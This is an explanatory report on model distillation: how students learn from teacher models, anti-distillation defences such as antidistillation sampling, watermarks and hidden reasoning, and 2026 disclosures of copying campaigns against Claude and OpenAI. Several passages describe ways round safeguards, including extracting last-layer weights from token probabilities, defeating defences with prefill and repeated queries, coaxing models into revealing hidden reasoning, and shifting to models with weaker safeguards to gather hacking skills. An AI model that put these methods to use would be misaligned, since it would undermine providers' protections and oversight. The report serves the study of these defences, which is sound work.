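Better training can't always make up for a student that is too small. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that calls a model repeatedly in a branching tree, and the student learned from the results. A student with 1.7 billion weights never matched the teacher, even when the researchers changed the mix of training data, trained it for longer and adjusted more of its weights. Giving the teacher more calls, up to 85 per problem, improved the teacher but not the student. A student with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher, although the larger model was presumably more capable to begin with.

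Students with under a billion weights learn less than larger ones, and less reliably. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found that they could pick up style, structure and some kinds of labelling, but results varied so much between otherwise identical training runs that the paper recommends more than three runs. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. This limits how capable a model someone can run on a laptop or phone, but it matters much less for a rival company, whose student may be nearly as large as the teacher.

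A model that does better on tests can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance exam questions. But models trained on QwQ's answers scored higher on average than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points when the answers were to programming questions and by 2.6 points when they were to mathematics questions. Models trained on programming answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 0.5 on the programming tests, compared with 29.5 for those trained on QwQ's.

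Lambert reports in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, which he attributes to subtle interactions in the data. In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have both struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers. If a middling open-weight model often teaches better than the best closed one, keeping the best one private protects less than its developer might hope. But this applies only to skills that both models have, because a weaker model can't supply solutions to problems it can't solve.

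### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

R1 acquired its reasoning ability through reinforcement learning, and the details show why a copier can't simply substitute saved answers for this stage. For an early version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem 16 times and gave each attempt a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer. It then scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

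advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write attempts with positive scores and less likely to write those with negative scores. Over the full run, R1-Zero made more than 5 million attempts, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

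The method makes the student more or less likely to do things it already does sometimes. The student may almost never write a solution like the teacher's, and training on that solution is just imitation again. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that using another model's output at this stage is harmful, and that the major gains in capability come from the student's own attempts.

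Copied answers can still help reinforcement learning get started. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Some fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can get a student to succeed occasionally. Beren considers this useful but replaceable, since a developer can instead have the model make a great many attempts and train it on the few correct ones. R1-Zero supports this argument, because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples before its reinforcement learning. The evidence is imperfect, though, because its base model's training data included web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models.

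On-policy distillation, a newer method, combines the two kinds of training. The student generates its own attempt and the teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for the whole attempt. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen3 team found that the method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Several developers, including DeepSeek and Nvidia, now use it to merge specialist models into one. The method needs the probability that the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote, which normally requires access to the teacher's weights. A company can therefore use its own models or open-weight models as teachers, but not a hosted model that returns only text.

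This obstacle may be weakening. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) presents a method for learning from a teacher available only as a hosted service. The student consults the teacher in ordinary text while working on long tasks, and training then uses the results of those consultations to score the student's own attempts. The full method scored 59.8, compared with 55.4 for imitating the teacher's replies and 52.1 for learning from the student's own unaided successes. Keeping the consultations but dropping the distillation step gave 47.5. The student also improved on two sets of programming tasks outside its training, where the 9-billion-weight student came within 0.3 points of a 35-billion-weight model. This is a single study with a small student, but it suggests that a teacher's text alone can be used for more than plain imitation.

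### Whether the student inherits the safeguards

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up some of the other model's safety behavior. The more ChatGPT output Gudibande and colleagues trained their models on, the less toxic text the models produced. The models also learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. The training output included refusals, so the models copied them along with ChatGPT's lists and confident tone.

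This depends on the copier leaving the refusals in the training data. A dataset of only mathematics problems contains hardly any, and a copier who wants a compliant model can delete them before training. DeepSeek trained R1 for safety in a late stage of reinforcement learning, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. R1's students never went through that stage, so any caution they have must come from R1's text or from the models they were built from.

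Even a cautious student model lacks the provider's filters and monitoring, which can matter a good deal. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate on its own and considerably better when an external risk control system checks its conversations. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *The Distillation Game* that distillation can speed the spread of abilities that matter for safety, as well as ones that were merely expensive to develop.

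### From small students to leading models

Nearly all these students were much weaker than their teachers, whereas the companies accused of copying Claude already had strong models of their own. A strong student has less to learn, but if Gudibande and colleagues are right that a good base model makes copying easier, it may learn what remains more quickly. Guha and colleagues leave open whether the gains from more data level off as a student approaches its teacher's ability. A student can sometimes surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks that skilful distillation from Opus was much of the reason.

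The best results also came from teacher models that show their full reasoning. Leading closed models mostly hide theirs, and Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Allouah and colleagues found that student models still gained some ability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models display, so hiding the full reasoning reduces what a copier learns but doesn't eliminate it. They worked with small models and mathematics problems, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to skills such as managing a long software project.

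A leading model also goes through many more stages of training after learning from copied answers, and the small experiments mostly stop before those stages begin. An early advantage could grow during reinforcement learning if it lets the student attempt problems otherwise out of reach, or it could disappear because the student would have learned the same things anyway. Lambert expects copied data to account for a shrinking share of final performance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and Beren argues that such data is far from the main driver of Chinese laboratories' progress. Both build models and know the process well, but they are giving their professional judgement and offer no controlled comparison. They also work on models that benefit from distillation, so they have some interest in the practice staying legal.

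Lambert thinks copying still helps a lot in one situation, when a developer moves into a field where its model can do almost nothing. His example is a benchmark of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A first batch of solutions from a leading model would give the follower something to build on, though it would still need a long time to generate more data, filter it and run reinforcement learning. If he is right, a leading developer gains the most from guarding its answers in the months after its model learns to do something that no other model can.

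## Experiments on making a model's answers useless for copying

A provider that wants to sell access to a new skill without letting others copy it can change its model's answers. It can leave out the reasoning, choose wording that is less useful for training another model (a "student"), or mark the text so that it can later recognise a student trained on it. Since 2025 researchers have tested all three methods, mostly with small models and mathematics problems. The defences often work when a copier trains on the answers unchanged, but they work much less well when the copier cleans up the answers, asks more questions or keeps training the student afterwards.

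### What providers stopped returning

Along with text, many early hosted models returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which customers could use to judge how sure the model was. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used those probabilities to recover the last-layer weights of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In these two models, that list had only 1,024 or 2,048 entries, while the vocabulary had tens of thousands of tokens. The scores therefore follow a pattern, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the layer with linear algebra, up to a change of coordinates.

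The method doesn't recover the layers beneath the last one, and the last layer can't generate text without them. Still, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers now restrict access to token probabilities because of the extraction risk. Anthropic also removed prefill, a feature that lets customers write the opening words of the model's reply, from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Honest customers had used it to control the format of answers.

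### Hiding the reasoning

To make copying harder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Honest users can no longer check the reasoning step by step, but they benefit slightly because a summary is less likely to repeat a password or API key that the model came across.

Replacing a model's reasoning trace with a summary protects only the trace. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a copier can ask a strong model to grade other answers and explain its grading in full, which puts sophisticated reasoning into the visible reply. Some copiers also try to obtain the traces themselves, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Claude's, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

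Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much summaries of a model's traces help someone copy it. They used an open model, whose full traces they could read, and had another model summarise those traces. They then trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a student model with 3 billion weights, on the full traces, and a second on approximate traces that a weak model had reconstructed from the summaries. A third copy was not trained on any traces. All three then went through reinforcement learning. The table gives their final scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on two harder sets of mathematics problems.

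| What the student copied first | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 30.5% |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 26.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the summaries helped the student as much as the full traces did on the harder sets. They had helped less before it (10.3 per cent against 13.7 on Minerva Math), so a test that stopped at that stage would have made the defence look better. On GSM8K, however, the student trained on summaries finished 12 points behind the one trained on full traces, and even below the one that had copied nothing. Averaged over all three sets, it gained only about two-fifths as much from copying as the student trained on full traces. Javaheri and colleagues concentrate on the harder sets because a copier would mainly want help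 with problems its own model can't solve. A second round of training, on harder problems, also removed the GSM8K loss and left the two students' averages at 31.0 and 32.3 per cent.

The benefit came from the summaries. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions gave the student no advantage.

Training the student on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini also worked about as well as training it on those models' hidden traces. Javaheri and colleagues could make this comparison because a security flaw let them recover the traces. Google had already fixed the flaw for Gemini, but Microsoft's cloud service, which sells the other two models, had not. Hiding the reasoning therefore works only if the provider and every reseller avoid such mistakes.

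The finding about summaries comes from a single small student. The researchers only had enough computing power to run reinforcement learning on models with at most 3 billion weights, and they tested only mathematics. Qwen2.5 students scored the same whatever they had copied, and students from two other model families were too weak to be informative. Javaheri and colleagues expect, but haven't shown, that summaries leak as much from larger models and in longer tasks such as programming.

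### Choosing words that teach badly

A provider could instead show the full reasoning and choose its wording so that a student learns little from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, worked out a way to do this one token at a time. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. For each token x that could come next, it estimates what training on x would do to the proxy:

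Δ(x) = proxy's loss after one training step on x − proxy's loss before that step

The loss measures how badly the proxy does at a task the provider wants to protect, so a positive Δ(x) means that the token is bad for students. The provider's model then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp( ln p(x)/T + λ × Δ(x) )

where p(x) is the token's ordinary probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that T is 1 and the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. If λ × Δ is 0 for the likelier token and 1 for the other, the second token's probability rises from 40 to 64 per cent. Both tokens are plausible, so the reader may notice nothing, but the student gets the worse lesson.

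Calculating Δ exactly would take a training step and a complete test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues approximate it by making a second copy of the proxy and shifting its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the worsened copy is more likely than the original to write a token, training on that token would probably make a model worse at the task. The comparison takes two extra runs of a small model at each position.

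In the test, a teacher model with 7 billion weights still answered 70 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly, while a student trained on its traces did worse than if it had never copied the teacher. Making the teacher's word choice more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. But the undefended teacher scores close to 90 per cent, so this level of protection would lower the accuracy honest users get by about 20 percentage points.

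It also makes the text worse to read. Libon and colleagues reproduce an answer to a question about how many minutes a man spends on his dog each day. The answer reaches the right total, 72, and then continues with many lines of "xD". For this reason, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should measure fluency and usability as well as the teacher model's accuracy.

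Allouah and colleagues propose a version called Product-of-Experts that needs less computation. It samples tokens in proportion to p(x)^(1−γ) × s(x)^γ, where p(x) and s(x) are the model's and the proxy's probabilities for the token and γ sets the strength. This steers the model away from text that is likely under the model but unlikely under the proxy, which is probably the text a copier would learn the most from. The method doesn't require an estimate of Δ, and it leaves the model's reasoning easier to follow.

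### Copiers who adapt

Savani and colleagues assumed a copier who trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues also considered a copier who gives more weight to the answers that help the student model most, and compared the two copiers on GSM8K.

| Defence | Provider's model | Student, all answers equal | Student, useful answers weighted | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
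| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling appears worthwhile against the simpler copier, since it lowers the student's accuracy by 23 points and that of the provider's model by 5. When the copier adapts, the student loses only about 5 points too, so honest users lose about as much accuracy as the copier does. Generating each answer also takes almost three times as long. The adapting copier in this test asked no extra questions and rewrote nothing, so a more determined one could probably recover more of the lost accuracy.

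Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether such a defence works requires specifying the attacker's query budget (how many requests the attacker can make), data budget (how many different questions the attacker has) and interface (what the service lets a customer send and see). They tested antidistillation sampling at five strengths, and the teacher (the model being copied) kept at least 70 per cent accuracy at each.

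Under the original conditions, with 5,231 questions and 5,231 queries, deleting the repeated nonsense from the answers was enough to raise the student above its untrained level at every strength. Using some of those queries to retry questions the teacher had got wrong made little further difference.

A larger query budget helped the student more, and with at least twice as many queries as questions, it recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest strengths. Stronger settings required more repeats, but they also make the teacher get more answers wrong, so honest users have to ask again more often too. When Libon and colleagues allowed the copier only as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers, the student still recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at those settings.

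Prefilling each reply with a single word weakened the defence further. It added about five points to the student's accuracy, and with enough queries the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths of the defence. After a sensible opening, the teacher's next token is more predictable, so the defence has fewer chances to change it. A provider that offers prefill would get far less protection than the original test suggested.

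Libon and colleagues held the data budget at 5,231 questions, so they did not test the effect of changing it. They expect the budget to matter, because good new questions are costly to write, whereas repeating an old one takes only another query.

The copier's training method also matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared ten defences against six copying methods, with 1,000 queries for each. Antidistillation sampling hurt a method that generates its own follow-up questions but had little effect on ordinary fine-tuning, the simplest method.

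Reinforcement learning may offer another way round the defence, though the evidence is weaker than the title of Javaheri and colleagues' paper suggests. They tested the defence at two settings, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10 and 30 per cent. A Qwen student with half a billion weights averaged 38.0 per cent after copying undefended answers, and 34.9 and 30.7 per cent after copying defended ones. Reinforcement learning brought all three versions of the student to about 41 per cent. But a student that had copied nothing reached 40.3 per cent, so copying had almost no lasting benefit, and the defence had little to prevent.

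Copying helped the Llama student more, as it reached 27.9 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 24.3 per cent without copying. With the defence switched on it reached only 22.3 and 21.4 per cent, so the copier would have done better not to copy. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can work in some cases. They object more strongly to the loss of accuracy, and think even 10 per cent would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

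### Altering answers for suspected copiers

If providers altered only the answers they send to suspected copiers, as US security agencies advised in September 2026, honest users would lose much less and providers could use harsher methods. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting a model's reasoning trace after the model has finished it. This cut a student model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge to about 10 per cent, close to guessing. Liu and colleagues found that the method had a fairly consistent but modest effect.

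A copier who notices the changes can discard the text or try to repair it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore changes only a few influential parts of each trace and keeps the rest coherent. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead changes style and structure, and a program that swapped words and reordered sentences did not remove the effect.

Some altered responses are already in use. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, showed that the service silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions, according to Libon and colleagues. A model trained on recordings of those sessions would presumably learn about tools that don't exist.

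It is hard to decide which customers to suspect of copying. Two of the detectors tested by Liu and colleagues detected a copier who generated questions from templates, but mostly couldn't distinguish questions taken from ordinary datasets from normal traffic. A provider that relied on them would miss careful copiers. If it suspected more customers, some honest ones would get worse answers without knowing why. For dangerous skills, Javaheri and colleagues think it makes more sense to refuse the subject to everyone, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5. The provider then doesn't have to identify the copier, but it also turns away people who want to fix their own software.

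### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's choice of words. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, then makes the model choose green tokens slightly more often. A student model trained on the text picks up a weaker form of the same bias, which is why *TextSeal* (2026) describes such a watermark as "radioactive".

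To check a suspected student, the provider counts green tokens in its output. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) treats this as a test of the hypothesis that the student's text is independent of the key. Suppose half of all tokens are green and the student writes 10,000 tokens. If the hypothesis is true and the tokens are independent of each other, the provider should find about 5,000 green ones, give or take 50, and would find 5,200 or more only about once in 30,000 tries. Tokens in real text are not fully independent, since a student can repeat green tokens already in its context, so *TextSeal* excludes those repeats. The check is easier if the student's weights are public, because the provider can then read the student's token probabilities directly.

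Watermarks don't hinder copying, and they seem to do little harm to honest users. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), 100 student models trained on watermarked traces did as well in mathematics on average as one trained on unmarked traces. If models learn as well from marked text, it has presumably kept most of its quality for human readers too.

A mark in a model's answers doesn't reliably carry over to a "student" model trained on them. Liu and colleagues tested three marking schemes and found that one often left no detectable signal in the student, while another sometimes moved the detection score in the wrong direction. A separate method, which uses a finished model's answers to test whether it was derived from the provider's model, didn't consistently rank copies above unrelated models. But these students were trained on only 1,000 answers, and training on millions might leave a clearer mark.

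Removing a mark can also damage the training data. For one of the schemes, paraphrasing the answers before training lowered the student's accuracy from 58.1 to 56.1 per cent. Translating them into French and back lowered it to 48.6 per cent.

Even a clear result would show only that the student had trained on marked text, not how its developer got the text. The developer could say that it had collected the text from public web pages, so the provider would also need account records to prove a breach of its terms. The provider could gather this proof only after the student had been trained.

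### Who pays

These defences mostly make copying more expensive. Asking every question twice undid the milder settings of antidistillation sampling. Doing so would double the estimated price of the answers that two Chinese laboratories collected from Claude, to between $6 million and $16 million. A university group might give up at that price, but a company that spends over $100 million a year on computing for research probably wouldn't. A provider that defends every answer also has to accept extra computing and lower quality on everything it sells, while the copier faces them only on the answers it collects.

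Javaheri and colleagues doubt that better wording can change this. A researcher who asks for the steps of a proof needs the same information as a copier training a model to write proofs, so a provider that leaves steps out withholds them from both. They suggest looking for copying across many related requests instead of defending each answer. That is hard to do in real time when a copier spreads its requests over many accounts, and they think providers have so far mostly recognised such campaigns only afterwards.

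## What AI companies found in their own traffic

Providers can search their records for past copying, and in 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published some of what they found. Their disclosures are the most direct evidence of copying by large companies, because the experiments with student models were mostly small. But the records are private, so outsiders mostly can't check the counts or the accusations.

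### The first counts, February 2026

On February 23, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the companies behind the 16 million exchanges that Toner cited to the Senate, and accused them of using fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

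MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted agentic skills, which a model needs to carry out a long task by itself with tools such as a code editor. MiniMax focused on programming and coordinating tools, while Moonshot also collected answers on data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. An ordinary customer would have little use for these alternatives, so this small part of the traffic is unusually good evidence of DeepSeek's purpose.

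Anthropic linked accounts to companies using network addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata. In some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity also matched its public product plans. Anthropic has high confidence in all three attributions. But this evidence is stronger for who sent the requests than for how they used the answers, since engineers at an AI company might also use Claude to write ordinary code.

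Anthropic has more evidence on MiniMax because it detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch quickly, but a copier can evidently start collecting a new model's answers almost at once, so most of the delay a developer can hope for comes from the time the copier then needs for training.

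Google and OpenAI both disclosed attempts to copy AI models in the same month. According to the Center for a New American Security, Google counted over 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's reasoning, but did not explicitly say who was behind it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to access American models, in a letter to the House Select Committee on China quoted by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that, by OpenAI's account, the copiers were trying to recreate the whole process of training a model, not just collect answers.

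### Seven companies by September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the table includes a rough daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
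| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

That totals about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged 670 each over their entire campaigns.

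Anthropic had already accused Alibaba once, in late June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The two counts shouldn't be added because their periods overlap, but at least 122 million of the exchanges in the September count were missing from the June one. Alibaba's traffic may have more than tripled after June 5. If so, Anthropic's bans did little to slow it, which fits Anthropic's account that when it closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another. Alternatively, Anthropic's first count may have missed much of the traffic that had already occurred.

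The companies used only some of these exchanges as training examples. Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning for supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic believes this reasoning went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and to research model design. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already taken from Claude. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data.

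Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training, so the same request could involve both unauthorised use and copying. The customers presumably didn't know that an American company was receiving their data. Anthropic found surveillance footage and working passwords among the requests. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, put the leak of Chinese users' data in its headline.

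Zhipu's campaign supports OpenAI's argument that copiers turn to the least protected provider. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu's employees then switched to another American developer's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which mainly graded the other model's answers. Anthropic saw that they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore did not stop Zhipu from getting hacking skills elsewhere.

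Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Claude Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Yet *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. If both statements are right, Zhipu caught up with Claude Mythos in this skill without training on its answers. Zhipu could have used answers from weaker models, its own training methods or both.

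### OpenAI's campaign and its count

On September 30 OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports that the company logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI tied only parts of the campaign to Moonshot, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

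Anthropic's count for Moonshot over roughly the same months is about 1,400 times as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to the company, whereas OpenAI counted only attempts to extract reasoning, so the gap doesn't mean Moonshot preferred Claude. The providers have no common definition of what to count, so ranking them by these totals isn't very informative.

OpenAI's later post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20) gives figures on enforcement. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI closes thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2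 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model is much better at resisting the attacks OpenAI tried, but the tests don't measure how it will fare against methods OpenAI hasn't thought of. The July campaign used a method that Johnson's headline calls novel.

### Resellers, routing services and the view from each company

The Chinese companies mostly bought access to these accounts from resellers, known in China as transfer stations. Most of the resellers' trade is unrelated to training models, since ordinary programmers and researchers in China also want Claude and ChatGPT for coding, translation and drafting. Their payments fund the accounts that a copying campaign can then use. The top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has made over 50,000 sales, according to the Center for a New American Security, and one large relay company lists the cost of bans among its normal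 operating expenses.

Routing services are a different and mostly legitimate business. A company such as OpenRouter gives programmers a single connection to many developers' models. It can send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for the task, and the programmer's product keeps working if one provider goes down. The model's developer may see only the routing service as its customer. The routing service knows more about who is behind a request, but has little reason to investigate because it earns money by handling as many requests as possible.

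The think tank sorts the evidence of copying into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from and how the customer behaves over time. A developer can see all four when customers use its own API, but only for the requests that arrive there. If a copier splits its requests for GPT-5.5 equally among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service and Amazon's, each company sees only a third of them and may not investigate. Whichever company runs the model still receives the prompts, so it can often tell that a request looks suspicious without being able to connect it to a campaign.

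The companies could pool what they see, but they worry that sharing information with competitors might breach US antitrust rules, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what they may disclose about customers. The Center for a New American Security wants the government to clarify that companies may exchange signs of copying as long as they leave out the content of prompts. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information, although xAI was not a member when the think tank wrote in June.

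A company can also copy a model without a campaign, by training on other people's exchanges with it. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on exchanges with Claude that it bought from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. SenseTime is a named example of the trade in logs, which Qian could report only as a claim among developers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect the exchanges. That inference is reasonable, though a reseller could also just want the profit. Anthropic gives no total number of exchanges for either company, and those that ordinary users had for their own reasons would be hard to count.

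### How much text the copiers collected

An exchange may be a single line or a long stretch of programming, so the counts mean little until someone converts them into text. Lambert's rounded estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens, in Interconnects, comes from multiplying Moonshot's and MiniMax's 16.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure by a low and a high guess at the tokens in each:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

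16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

The table applies the same assumption to some of the other counts and sets them beside two known training sets.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Google's reported campaign | 1 to 2.5 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 | about 6.4 billion |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
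| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, February disclosure | 150 to 400 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges, May to July | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

Moonshot and MiniMax thus collected roughly 20 to 60 times as much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Lambert thinks a dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be very reasonable, so the two companies could have used much of what they collected.

If the February total were divided equally among the three companies, each would have 50 to 130 billion tokens, about 8 to 20 times R1's fine-tuning set. The Center for a New American Security overstates the difference when it argues that even a divided total exceeds R1's set by orders of magnitude. The shares were also unequal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than R1's set. Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's share on its next model negligible and suspects that a small team collected the data without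 much of the company knowing. He may be right about February, but DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 80 times as large.

The estimate of trillions of tokens for Alibaba looks suspiciously high. The small Apertus models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning a model takes far less. Lambert made his assumption for different campaigns, and it may not suit this one. A model doing a long task can send a separate request at every step and repeat much of the earlier text each time, so one job may count as dozens of exchanges that contain little new material. The amount of useful text could be ten times smaller than the estimate, which would still be very large.

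### Why the counts could be too low or too high

Providers can count only the campaigns they catch, so people usually assume the real total is higher. The Center for a New American Security thinks it is probably far higher across all American providers. The gap can be large, judging by the 122 million missing Alibaba exchanges. Some requests that reach Claude through other companies' clouds may also never enter Anthropic's records.

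Some counts may also be too high. Resellers mix their customers' requests together, so a provider that attributes a whole pool of accounts to one company will include other customers' requests. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it associates with Alibaba, and it hasn't published how it separates them. The totals also include engineering help and forwarded customer requests that may never have entered a training set. These problems make a figure such as 151 million less precise than it looks, but they don't cast much doubt on the claim that large campaigns took place.

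### From volume to benefit

A company can collect a lot of text and gain little from it. Lambert calls quantity a crude measure because turning a teacher model's answers into a better student model is itself a research problem. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

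The Center for a New American Security infers that distillation helped the companies because they kept doing it. It argues that for capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, continuing without a benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". But even at Gemini's list price, the answers MiniMax collected would have cost at most about 5 per cent of what it reported spending on research computing in a year. A company would reasonably spend that much on something that might help a little, so MiniMax's persistence shows that it expected some benefit, but not that it depended on one.

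Both providers have done their own research. Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve programming, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects. The September report gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the gains were or how strong the student was before distillation.

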